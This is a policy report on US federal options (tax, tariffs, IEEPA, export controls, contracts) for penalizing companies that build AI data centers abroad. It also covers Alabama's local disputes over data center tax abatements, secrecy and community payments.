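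The tax code already treats servers in the United States better than servers abroad. Under a law Trump signed in July 2025, a company can deduct the whole cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the year it starts using it. Equipment used mainly outside the country does not qualify, so the company has to deduct its cost evenly over a fixed period, which is five years for computers. The rules treat the equipment as entering use halfway through the first year, so the deductions continue into a sixth year.

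Suppose an American company buys $1 billion of servers and pays the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate. If the servers are in Texas, the company deducts the full $1 billion at once and saves $210 million in tax. If they are in Finland and the company owns them directly, it saves the same $210 million, but more slowly. The table discounts the later savings at 8 percent a year, because money that arrives later is worth less.

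| Year | Share of cost deducted | Tax saved | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $21 million | $21.0 million |
| 2 | 20% | $42 million | $38.9 million |
| 3 | 20% | $42 million | $36.0 million |
| 4 | 20% | $42 million | $33.3 million |
| 5 | 20% | $42 million | $30.9 million |
| 6 | 10% | $21 million | $14.3 million |
| Total | 100% | $210 million | $174.4 million |

The tax savings on the Texas servers are thus worth about $36 million more, or 3.6 percent of the servers' price. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the gap would be only $19 million. The building makes almost no difference, since a company deducts its cost over 39 years at home and 40 abroad. For a one-gigawatt data center that costs $44 billion, including $30 billion of computing hardware, the tax rules provide a modest subsidy for building at home of roughly $1.1 billion, or 2.4 percent of the total cost.

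The tax calculation is different if a foreign subsidiary owns the servers. A Finnish subsidiary is developing Google's new sites. If it owns the servers, it first deducts their cost from its taxable profit in Finland under Finnish rules, and Finland taxes the remaining profit at a rate that was 20 percent in 2026. The United States then taxes the American parent on the subsidiary's profit at a reduced rate of about 12.6 percent, with a credit for 90 percent of the foreign tax. If the subsidiary pays about 14 percent or more abroad, the credit usually leaves little for the United States to collect, so slower American deductions cost the parent little or nothing.

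A company that uses a subsidiary may pay less tax in total than it would at home, because the subsidiary's profits are also taxed at the lower rate. So the tax code clearly favors American servers only when the same company owns both them and the foreign ones. Congress could penalize foreign data centers by removing the reduced rate or the credits for income they earn. That would be simpler than creating a new tax, though officials would still have to calculate how much of a subsidiary's profit came from its data centers.

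### Tariffs

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. Google's Finnish data centers will send out search results, maps and answers from Gemini, which are not goods. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that digital files sent over the internet are not "articles" under one trade law, and the main tariff laws use the same word. The United States could punish Finland for hosting Google by putting a tariff on Finnish paper or ships, but Google would not pay it.

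In 2025, Trump claimed a much wider power to impose tariffs. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats, to put duties on imports from nearly every country. The law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a national emergency, and the administration argued that this included taxing imports. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in *Learning Resources* on February 20, 2026. The decision removed the legal basis for many of the 2025 tariffs, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

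The Court's reasoning would apply equally to an emergency tax on foreign data centers. Roberts wrote that a power to regulate something does not include a power to tax it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, in his example, can regulate securities trading but cannot tax it. All six justices in the majority joined that part of the opinion. Only three of them also relied on the disputed "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a very important power. Trump would therefore need several justices to change their reading of the statute, not just their view of the doctrine.

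Other laws let the president set tariffs, but with limits. One caps a temporary import surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days, and two others cap duties at 50 percent. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 has no such cap. It lets the president adjust imports of a product after the Commerce Department investigates and finds that they threaten national security.

Trump used Section 232 for the chip tariff he announced on January 14, 2026, in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The 25 percent tariff applies only to a narrow group of advanced chips and products containing them. Chips for American data centers are exempt, as are those for repairs, research, startups and several other uses in the United States. The tariff therefore falls on imports not intended for use in the country, according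 to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

The 25 percent tariff on advanced chips penalizes one way of supplying a foreign data center. An importer that re-exports goods can normally reclaim most of the duty, but Trump ruled out refunds for this tariff. If a company brings advanced chips from Taiwan to Texas, puts them in servers and ships the servers to Finland, it can owe 25 percent of the chips' value. The company can avoid the tariff by having the servers assembled outside the United States and shipped directly to Finland.

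The government could apply the tariff to chips bound for data centers abroad by requiring them to pass through the United States first. It did this for China in January 2026, when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips on condition that they first undergo testing in the United States, where they incur the tariff. Using the same method for Finland would come closest to the tax Trump described. A company could reasonably argue in court that the charge was a tax on exports, since the chips would enter the country only to be re-exported.

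### Using the chip exemption as leverage

The exemption for domestic data centers may give the president more power over companies that build abroad than the tariff does. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid little of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion, although the January tariff is too narrow to cover every unit.

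Losing the exemption would be expensive. In *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that represents companies including Amazon and Google, calculated that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on building a data center in the United States. CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, but this one is plausible. Computing hardware makes up about 68 percent of the cost of a typical data center as estimated by Epoch AI, so a 25 percent tariff on all of it would add 17 percent.

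The president could offer the exemption only to companies that keep their new data centers in the United States. For a company building a gigawatt of data centers there, losing the exemption would cost nearly $7 billion at CCIA's rate, almost half the price of Google's entire Finnish plan. But if a company built in Finland anyway, the penalty would make its American data centers more expensive, and Trump wants more data centers built in the United States.

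The administration has considered similar conditions. The January proclamation describes a possible second phase with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said the administration planned a broad chip tariff, with an exemption for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Making the relief depend on where a company builds data centers would be a small change to these plans, though nobody has proposed it.

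*What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) notes that the exemption was always provisional. Lutnick was due to report to Trump by July 1 on the market for data center chips so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The Commerce Department had not published a report by late August, and on October 23 CCIA described the exemption as still under review. CCIA also notes that the exemption covers only data centers above 100 MW, and wants the administration to extend it to smaller ones.

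CCIA feared that separate tariffs on countries with excess industrial capacity would also hit servers. However, 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* that those tariffs exclude semiconductors and IT equipment. Section 232 therefore remains the main risk to the exemption.

A company that lost the exemption because it built a data center in Finland could argue that Section 232 concerns imports that threaten national security, and that the data center has nothing to do with them. But courts have given presidents wide discretion under this law. In 1976 the Supreme Court let Gerald Ford use it to charge license fees on imported oil, and *Learning Resources* left that decision in place.

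### A ban instead of a tax

Under the Court's ruling, the president cannot use IEEPA to put even a 1 percent tax on a foreign transaction, but the law expressly lets him "prohibit" the transaction. It covers transactions involving any property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. That could include Google's purchase of land in Muhos or its electricity contract with Fortum, a Finnish company.

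In 2023 Joe Biden used IEEPA to order limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing and some kinds of AI. The limits took effect in January 2025. A similar order could ban American companies from building large AI data centers abroad, or require them to get a license first.

Violating an order under IEEPA carries a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, so in principle a $15 billion project could draw a $30 billion fine. If Trump's "tremendous penalties" meant anything beyond a tax, these fines are the clearest legal way to impose them. But they would punish companies for breaking a ban, so he could not charge them as a fee for permission to build.

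The president would first have to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from outside the country. Trump could name China as the threat, but he would have to explain better than he did on November 20 how China would benefit from a Google data center in Finland.

Courts rarely question whether an emergency is real, so companies would probably challenge the order on other grounds. IEEPA does not let the president restrict the flow of information, even indirectly, and federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A company could argue that a data center exists to send and receive information. The government would answer that it was regulating construction and electricity contracts, whatever data the building later handled. No court has settled whether the limit applies to data centers.

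Congress could also vote to end the emergency, but Trump could veto the resolution. The Democrats' new majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

### Export controls

Export controls are the government's most practical means of stopping a foreign data center, because a data center is useless for AI without advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export license and for which destinations. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to chips sent directly from Taiwan to Finland, which a U.S. tariff cannot. The rules classify chips by performance, not brand, so Google could not avoid them by designing its own AI chips.

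Finland has not been a target so far. Biden's January 2025 rule on AI chips, which Trump's administration never enforced, put Finland among 18 allies that faced few restrictions. But in early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American permission for nearly all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

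Under the draft, officials also considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees in return for exports of 200,000 chips or more, according to the Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld (2026). By Lennart Heim's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus, 200,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would need about 400 MW. Google's plan for four sites in Finland, totaling roughly 340 MW, might have stayed just below the threshold. If it had exceeded the threshold, the condition would have applied to Finland's government, which has much less money than the UAE to invest in American data centers.

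The department withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for comment. An official told Reuters that it "was always a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead in AI while protecting national security. The department could revive the idea without Congress.

The rule that Commerce did issue, on November 16, has a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot buy the chips. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

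The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A fairly small cluster of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Companies cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among connected sites, because the rule counts those sites together. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which the department considers a smaller security risk.

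The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. But it exempts chips for companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements. The department granted this exemption four days before Trump threatened to penalize American companies for building data centers abroad.

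The department could block Google in Finland by changing the same rule. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Because American companies are exempt, the department would also have to remove the exemption, at least for Finland. It would also need a new justification, because few people would believe that Finland is likely to pass Google's chips to China.

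The department could act quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment period before the November rule took effect. The rule took effect on November 19, three days after its release, and the public has until January 19, 2027, to comment on it.

Companies would find an export rule harder to challenge than a tariff. The 2018 law exempts export controls from the statute that lets courts strike down arbitrary regulations. A company could still claim that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the law, but it could not win just by showing that the rule was unreasonable.

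The president can use export controls to stop a shipment but cannot lawfully use them to tax it. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, a ban that *Learning Resources* mentions in its reading of IEEPA. The 2018 law also prohibits fees for processing export licenses. The constitutional ban may not apply to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Finland, since they never leave an American state, but the department would still need a law allowing it to collect the money.

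In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Critics called this an illegal export tax, but the companies most likely to have standing to sue had agreed to pay because they wanted the licenses. If Google agreed to make a similar payment for its chips in Finland, the government might collect something very like Trump's tax without any court deciding whether it was legal.

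### Contracts, mergers and licenses

The government could also put pressure on these companies through its many unrelated dealings with them. Officials could delay decisions a company needs, or suggest that it would be treated better if it built at home. Trump's September post about Google was a mild form of this pressure.

**Contracts.** Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Agencies could favor bidders that keep their data centers in the United States, and they have good reason to for secret military work. Penalizing a bidder for a separate commercial site in Finland would be harder to justify. A losing bidder can protest if an agency ignores its own criteria. Several appeals courts also refused to let Biden use his contracting powers to require contractors' workers to be vaccinated. The contract may also be too small to change Google's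 plans, since its parent, Alphabet, spends $9 billion on capital projects in about 16 days.

In a merger review, the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission can investigate a large acquisition and ask a court to block it. The agency has to show that the acquisition would harm competition, and building a data center abroad is not evidence of that. But a long investigation can ruin a deal even if no court rules on it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investment for security risks, is less useful for this purpose because it examines foreign buyers of American businesses, not American companies building abroad.

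**Licenses.** The Commerce Department could remove an American company from its July list of companies that can receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. That would threaten the company's work in Abu Dhabi but not its work in Finland. Companies also need federal licenses to land undersea cables in the United States, and Google owns or shares several of these cables.

A company can challenge informal pressure in court if it can prove that an official refused a contract or license for an improper reason, but this is difficult when the official gives a different reason or delays the decision. The company must also consider how a lawsuit would affect its next application. Google has particular reason to avoid another dispute with the government because the Justice Department has already sued it twice, over its search and advertising businesses. Informal pressure is legally the weakest of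 these methods, but it is the only one Trump could use against Google's Finnish plan without publishing a rule or asking Congress for anything.

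## Alabama: a report on the threat and the local disputes behind it

On November 20, the day of Trump's news conference, Alabama Public Radio added a local angle to the Associated Press story. In *Company thinking about a data center in Alabama*, Duggins (2026) reported that the threat could mean penalties for "one company" considering building a data center in the state. The report's summary does not name the company or say whether it has plans abroad. The station tagged the report with Tuscaloosa County, Mobile County and Huntsville, but these are in different parts of the state, so the tags do not identify the company.

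Google is one company with projects in both places, though nothing in the summary points to it. It plans to build in Finland. In June it announced a $1.5 billion expansion of its data center on the site of a former coal plant in Jackson County, Alabama, according to Connect FM's *On the site of a former Alabama coal plant, Google bets big* (2026).

The tax would penalize companies for building abroad, not for building in Alabama. A company that built only in Alabama would owe nothing, and one that built in both Alabama and Finland would owe the same tax on the Finnish site as if it had never considered Alabama. Daly and Cooper report that Trump gave no details of enforcement, so a company cannot tell whether an American project would count in its favor. If anything, the threat helps Alabama by making foreign sites more expensive.

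A company that chose Alabama would probably find local officials more welcoming than residents. Ballotpedia's count of the November ballot measures includes none in Alabama, so councils and commissions have made the decisions. In Bessemer, Brookwood and Lowndes County, they approved requests for three very large projects over residents' objections.

### The 2026 tax law

Alabama attracts data centers partly with tax abatements. Under the old rules, the largest data centers can receive them for up to 30 years. House Bill 399 cuts the maximum to 20 years for abatements granted on or after January 1, 2027. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Senate sends bill to limit data center tax breaks to governor* (2026), and it became law on April 17, according to LegiScan's *AL HB399* (2026).

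Companies can still get the other ten years, but the Alabama Legislature's *1st Jones Amendment to HB399* (2026) requires them to meet the law's investment thresholds and sign a binding agreement to make "qualified local investments" in the community. The agreement must describe what the investments are, when the company will make them and what they are worth. The state's revenue and commerce departments and the local governing body must all approve it.

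The amendment came from Andrew Jones, a Republican state senator who had sponsored a similar bill in March. Senators who supported that bill cited data centers' high energy use and rising utility costs, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Senate passes bill to rein in data center tax incentives* (2026). But they did not want to end the tax breaks altogether, and the new law extends the abatement program, which was due to expire in 2028.

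The abatement's terms depend on when officials grant it, not when construction starts. A developer who wants a 30-year abatement without a local investment agreement must therefore get approval by December 31, 2026, which also gives opponents a reason to try to delay approval past that date.

The extra ten years add relatively little to an abatement's value, because the savings come so late. At a discount rate of 8 percent, an abatement that saves a company $1 million a year is worth $9.8 million today if it lasts 20 years and $11.3 million if it lasts 30, an increase of about 15 percent. The difference may be even smaller in practice, because much of the saving on sales tax comes when the company first equips the building.

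### Bessemer: construction beside homes

Bessemer is a majority-Black city near Birmingham. The developer QTS is building a $14.5 billion data center there, known as Project Marvel, on hundreds of acres of forest beside a residential neighborhood.

The project needed a zoning change, which the city's zoning commissioners recommended in June 2025 before a room full of opponents. The next month, the local water utility said it could not meet the project's demand without "significant upgrades". Residents went to a city council meeting on July 15 to object, and the developer suggested that their concerns were based on misinformation (Hedgepeth and Isom, 2025, *Fact-Checking Claims About a Proposed Hyperscale Data Center*). The city later approved the rezoning, according to *Federal Actions and Local Decisions Shape Data Center Expansion*.

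Mayor Kenneth Gulley supported the project and signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developers, so residents knew very little about it. In September 2026, after 16 years in office, he lost a runoff by a wide margin to Louise Alexander, a former council member and state representative. Alexander said the lack of transparency had given her campaign momentum, and she promised to make the city's contracts with the data center public (Blackmore, 2026, *A Massive Data Center Helped Topple a Mayor. What's Next?*). She took office on October 5.

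Her election did not stop the project. Alexander asked QTS to pause construction and meet with her, but QTS kept working and postponed the meeting, according to Marketplace's *Alabama residents weigh fighting or fleeing new data center* (2026). Around mid-October, crews began cutting down trees less than 100 yards from the nearest homes, starting at 6:30 every morning.

Bessemer's voters replaced their mayor after the city had approved the rezoning, whereas in St. Charles, Missouri, the developer withdrew before the council voted. A new mayor can ask a developer to stop but has little power to force it to unless the city's contracts allow it. Charles Miller, policy director of the Alabama Rivers Alliance, an environmental group, told Marketplace he could not understand why elected officials had not insisted on something "ironclad".

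QTS says on its website that the data center will generate more than $1 billion in tax revenue over 20 years, an average of more than $50 million a year. The total is about 7 percent of the project's cost. The company also promises $10,000 for college to every local high school graduate over the next four years, and says it will pay for its own energy and reduce noise. Miller objects that it has not given any benchmarks. Without a specific noise limit at the property line, for example, nobody can show that the company has broken its promise to reduce noise.

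QTS has offered to buy the house of a man whose backyard borders the site. He and his wife have lived there for 43 years. She is blind and spends her time on the front porch with an app that identifies birds by their songs. He says she can no longer hear the birds because of the land clearing, and he fears the data center will drown them out once it is running. A buyout at a fair price would protect him from a fall in his home's value, but it would not replace the birdsong his wife has lost.

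Another resident, Heidi Colpo, said the only reason she had heard for building quickly was "some sort of race against other countries", and she did not think the race was that important. Ten days later, Trump gave much the same reason for keeping data centers in the United States.

### Brookwood: $13.5 million a year

Brookwood, a town of about 2,500 people in Tuscaloosa County, negotiated under similar secrecy but got much more specific terms. The developer is Applied Digital, a Dallas company, and Kayvens LLC will be the long-term tenant.

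In June 2026 Applied Digital announced a new campus without saying where it would be. In September Brookwood's city council voted to rezone a residential area. Thatcher Rotenberry, a student from the town, said the mayor, Joe Barger, had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had warned people at the first meeting that he would cut them off if they said "data centers". Barger said residents did not learn the purpose of the rezoning until the day the council approved it, according to Marketplace's *Data center opposition is forging unlikely bipartisan alliances in Alabama* (2026). He defended the agreement, saying it kept him from leaking information to competing developers and that voters should trust the leaders they had elected. Preventing leaks to competitors is a weak reason for secrecy once a council is voting on a rezoning in public.

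The terms became public later that month. Everett (2026), in *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center*, reports that the county's economic development authority gave the project a 20-year abatement, ten years less than the maximum. In return, the developer agreed to make 20 annual community payments of $13.5 million, starting when the data center goes into service. The authority calls these payments the first of their kind for an Alabama data center. They total $270 million, or 8.4 percent of the project's $3.2 billion cost.

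At a discount rate of 8 percent, the 20 payments are worth about $133 million on the day the data center opens, or 4.1 percent of its $3.2 billion cost. That cost may exclude most of the servers. Applied Digital has signed a 210 MW lease for the site. At Epoch AI's typical costs, a data center with that much server power would cost about $2.9 billion without computing hardware, and the hardware would add another $6.3 billion. So the $3.2 billion probably covers mainly the building and its power and cooling equipment. If the tenant's servers are extra, the undiscounted payments, which total $270 million, are less than 3 percent of the full cost.

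The payments also partly replace taxes that the developer would otherwise owe. The abatement is worth about $314.5 million over 20 years, and the payments offset 86 percent of it. Six public bodies will divide the payments roughly as they divide local taxes: the cities of Brookwood, Tuscaloosa and Northport, the county, its road commission and a public hospital authority. Unlike the taxes they replace, the payments are fixed in advance. That protects local budgets if the equipment loses value, but inflation will reduce what $13.5 million can buy by the twentieth payment.

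The abatement does not cover school taxes, which should bring in about $131.5 million over the same period. The agreement also requires a closed-loop cooling system, which sends coolant through sealed pipes instead of continuously drawing water. It covers only 160 of the roughly 1,283 acres the developer has bought. To build on the rest, the developer would need new abatement and community benefits agreements, so the county could ask for more money.

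Residents mostly object to living near the data center, and the payments do little to address their concerns. Rotenberry worries about noise, heat, and air and water pollution near the middle school he attended. Rachael Schaffer, who lives downstream, fears that runoff will damage the creek behind her house. Rotenberry works for a Democratic congressional campaign and Schaffer describes herself as pretty conservative, but they oppose the project together.

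Nick Phillips of Applied Digital told a town meeting that trees would shield neighbors from noise and light, electricity rates would not go up, and trucks would take away any used coolant. Sealed pipes and removal by truck address the fear of coolant in the creek, but not rain running off a large building site. Phillips also said that people around the county had been "very positive". Schaffer and Rotenberry say that the overwhelming majority of their neighbors agree with them, and no vote or local poll has settled who is right.

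People in town also disagree about how many data centers are coming. Opponents say there could be three. Barger says there is only one, and called people who say otherwise "ignorant". But Marketplace found that Brookwood had already rezoned a second parcel for a company with ties to data center development, and that the owner of a third has an address linked to Provident Data Centers. Both sides could be right if only one project has been formally proposed. In early November, Applied Digital's project was the closest to starting construction.

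### Lowndes County: two lawsuits

The largest of the three projects is planned for the poorest of the three places, Lowndes County, southwest of Montgomery. Lambda, an AI cloud company, plans to build a 1,500 MW data center there for $33.1 billion, on a site that Cloverleaf Infrastructure prepared under the name Project Red Clay. The county has had a raw sewage crisis for decades, serious enough that a United Nations representative came to investigate, according to *‘I Know I Couldn’t Live Here’* (Bethune and Baratta, 2026).

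Cloverleaf assembles land and power connections, then transfers the project to the company that will use it. By the time residents learned about the plan in April 2026, Cloverleaf had bought more than 800 acres without naming the user. The site is half a mile from a field where civil rights marchers camped in 1965 on their way from Selma to Montgomery.

The main dispute has been over the tax abatement. In April, Commissioner Dickson Farrior moved to refuse one before anyone had requested it, but the motion failed. He then proposed that the county grant an abatement only to the eventual owner and operator, which would have forced that company to identify itself before the county gave up any revenue. The commission postponed the proposal twice in June and rejected it 3–2 in July, according to Blevins (2026), in *Mystery data center could receive 30-year tax break*. Commissioner Robert Harris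 thought the county should wait for a formal request before considering any incentives.

Residents also complained about the effect on their homes. Tom Gardner, a minister who lives on the edge of the site, told commissioners he had heard assurances that property values would rise but had read that they would fall. He visited seven nearby churches and asked their pastors to send people to Cloverleaf's open house. By August a group called Protect Lowndes County had organized, and billboards against the project were going up along major highways, according to *Billboards go up in opposition to Lowndes County data center* (Knowles, 2026). *Lowndes County residents demand transparency in hyperscale data center development* (Barrett) reports that at least 150 people went to the courthouse that month to demand more information. In late October, signs against the data center outnumbered election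 signs, according to *Wary of data center health impacts, some rural Alabamians are fighting back* (Marketplace, 2026).

The commission approved the abatement 3–2 on October 13. It is worth more than $2.7 billion in state and local taxes, according to Walter (2026) in *Lowndes County Commission sued over data center tax break*. Less than two weeks earlier, Bethune and Baratta had described the whole project as a $1.5 billion facility. That figure may have covered only part of the work, but the difference shows how little the public could know about what the commission would be approving. The NAACP criticized the vote, and advocates said it left residents without answers about the project's effects, according to Walter (2026) in *Tax break for Lowndes County data center draws backlash*.

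Residents sued the commission that month. On November 3, Protect Lowndes County and the Alabama Rivers Alliance filed a second lawsuit, with lawyers from two national and regional environmental groups. They accuse the commission of breaking the state's Open Meetings Act in three ways:

- It led residents to believe it would consider the abatement on October 20, then approved it a week earlier.
- Commissioners discussed the project without using their microphones, so the public could not hear them.
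- They arbitrarily limited public comment and cut off people who opposed the tax breaks.

The plaintiffs also say the county failed to release public records about the project, and they want the court to invalidate the abatement. The allegation about the date should be the easiest to check, because the commission's notices and minutes ought to show what it told the public.

A victory for the plaintiffs would not ban the data center, because the commission could hold a proper meeting and vote the same way again. A second vote in 2027 would come under the new state law, but this might matter less than opponents hope. The commission granted Lambda's project a 20-year abatement, according to *Yellowhammer News*, and the law still allows 20-year abatements after the deadline. The law also requires companies to pay certain taxes on purchases, which could cost the developer money, but a long delay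 might hurt the project more.

Lambda formally announced the project the day after the second lawsuit. The company expects construction to begin in the first quarter of 2027 and take up to five years. It promises more than 1,000 construction jobs and more than 225 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $147 million invested. Alabama Power would supply the electricity if regulators approve. Lambda says it will pay for all the power and grid equipment it needs, and both companies have signed the White House's ratepayer pledge, according to *Lambda announces $33.1 billion AI data center in Lowndes County* (Gallagher, 2026).

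Lambda and Cloverleaf will pay $10 million under a community benefits agreement with a local foundation. Brookwood's payments are 27 times as large, for a project that costs a tenth as much. Most of the gap disappears when taxes are included.

| | Brookwood | Lowndes County |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cost | $3.2 billion | $33.1 billion |
| Taxes abated | $314.5 million (9.8% of cost) | $2.7 billion (8.2%) |
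| Community payments | $270 million (8.4%) | $10 million (0.03%) |
| Projected tax revenue | About $170 million (5.3%) | $3.4 billion (10.3%) |
| Payments and taxes together | $440 million (13.8%) | $3.4 billion (10.3%) |

The comparison is rough because the Brookwood figures cover 20 years, while those for Lowndes County run through 2049 and include state taxes. The two announced costs also may not include the same equipment, and the developers and local officials have reason to choose optimistic projections. Still, the Lowndes project would benefit the public mostly through taxes, so the size of its community agreement is a poor measure of whether the county got a good deal.

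Schools would receive more than $1.6 billion of the tax revenue, or about $63,000 per student each year. The per-student figure is so high partly because the district is small, with an implied enrollment of only about 1,200. For a poor county this is the strongest argument for the project, and the schools would be much better off even if the projection is far too high. Lambda has also mentioned that it could help pay for sewage treatment, but it has not committed to this. The county is known for its sewage crisis, so residents could reasonably want that commitment in the contract.

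### City moratoria and the governor's race

Some Alabama cities have decided to write rules before a developer arrives. Fort Payne approved a six-month moratorium in June 2026, although nobody had proposed a data center there, and Cullman also paused development (Blevins, 2026, *Cullman, Fort Payne join growing list of Alabama cities*). A company could still look for a site elsewhere in the state, but the three approvals described above don't mean that every Alabama town would approve a data center.

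Data centers also came up in the race to succeed Governor Kay Ivey, between US Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, and former senator Doug Jones, a Democrat. Both candidates were discussing the issue in the final week, though grocery and gasoline prices also seemed to be a major concern for voters, according to Green (2026) in *Data centers in Alabama and how they might figure into the race*.

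Tuberville wanted Alabama to build data centers but said the process had to be transparent. He believed that people would support more of them once they had the facts, according to *Tuberville continues push for data centers* (Yaffee, 2026). Openness would remove one complaint, since residents in all three places objected to secrecy, but it would not address objections to noise or to building near a middle school. Nationally, opposition grew as data centers got more attention, which suggests that lack of information was not the main reason people opposed them.

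When Tuberville returned to the issue in October, the Alabama Political Reporter ran an opinion piece with a headline saying it "can't be good for him". Alabama's Democratic congresswoman Terri Sewell had taken the opposite position in July, when she backed a bill to pause new data centers nationwide until Congress had dealt with the matter (Yaffee, 2026, *Sewell breaks with Tuberville, Trump on data centers, backs moratorium bill*).

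Tuberville probably won, since Alabama is not among the governorships that Democrats reportedly took from Republicans in November. The new governor will have some direct influence over future projects because he will choose the heads of the commerce and revenue departments. From January 1, both must approve any data center tax abatement longer than 20 years.

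## Payments, permits and federal override: efforts to get American sites approved

Companies that build data centers in the United States need communities that will accept them, whatever happens to the tax on foreign sites. By December 2026 there were three responses to a community's refusal. Developers could offer money. Congress had just sped up federal permits, which shortens other delays but does not overturn a refusal. A higher level of government could also take the decision away from the community, as West Virginia had already done.

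### The two payments Trump cited

"Make [data center builders] pay you, make them pay your community," Trump told Americans on November 20, according to Daly and Cooper. He said builders in Louisiana paid teachers $50,000 to get a project approved and residents somewhere else got $10,000 each, but he named neither community. Stan reported that he added, "It's okay with me," and urged people to "make the deal."

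Public school teachers in Richland Parish, where Meta is building its Hyperion data center, received bonuses of up to $50,000, according to Raw Story's *Trump claim shredded as demonstrably false by local TV station* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by David Hammer of the New Orleans station WWL-TV. The money came from a surge in sales tax revenue during construction, so Meta paid it as tax after it already had permission to build, not in exchange for approval. The bonuses may shrink when construction ends and Meta buys less.

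The $10,000 payments are harder to verify. In an October 21 post, Trump urged developers to pay a "dividend" to communities, residents or both, and said such deals had changed people's minds. He identified no project or amount, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026). Five days later he told a Detroit television station that everybody in a Louisiana community had received a $10,000 check. Hammer found no evidence of this. Two opponents who live beside Hyperion said they had received nothing, and a spokesperson for the state's economic development agency said that if there were such payments, "I'd be shouting it from the rooftops." By November 20 Trump was no longer saying that the $10,000 payments had been made in Louisiana.

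Residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, rejected an offer of $10,000 checks. Residents of Eagle Rock Resort, which has hundreds of homes in the woods, oppose both a data center proposed nearby and the high-voltage lines that would come with it. The headline of eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026) gives one view of the money. Collins (2026), in *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*, connected the offer to Trump's October post, though Trump never mentioned Hazle Township.

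Trump also said the companies would build their own power plants and local electricity would get cheaper. In Richland Parish, the utility Entergy Louisiana is seeking approval for more than 5 gigawatts of new plants to supply Hyperion. Entergy says its 20-year deal with Meta could save other customers $4 billion. Opponents fear those customers will pay part of the $20 billion in new infrastructure costs. Entergy has kept most of the details secret, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

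### What the companies promised

The largest technology companies made a series of new promises in autumn 2026, which Levy and Huamani described two weeks before the election.

| Subject | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tax breaks | Google will pay full real property tax on the land and buildings of all new campuses. Microsoft will give up a couple of local tax breaks. | Taxes on servers, and state sales tax exemptions |
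| Secrecy | Amazon, Google and Microsoft say they have stopped requiring officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Meta is reviewing its use of them. | Agreements signed by partners and contractors |
| Power | All four signed the White House pledge in March to pay for new generation and grid upgrades. | Who enforces it |
| Local funds | Meta and Amazon will each spend $1 billion "in the coming years". Google says its local investments will reach $1 billion by the end of 2027. | How much any one town gets |
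| Pollution and water | Amazon will use cleaner backup generators and disclose more about energy and water use. | Limits on either one |

Google's tax promise is limited to real property, which includes land and buildings but usually not the more expensive servers. Nearly 40 states exempt data centers from sales tax, and Google did not offer to give up those exemptions.

The three local funds total $3 billion, about half of one percent of the more than $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Meta's $1 billion would pay for fewer than four agreements the size of the one in Brookwood, Alabama.

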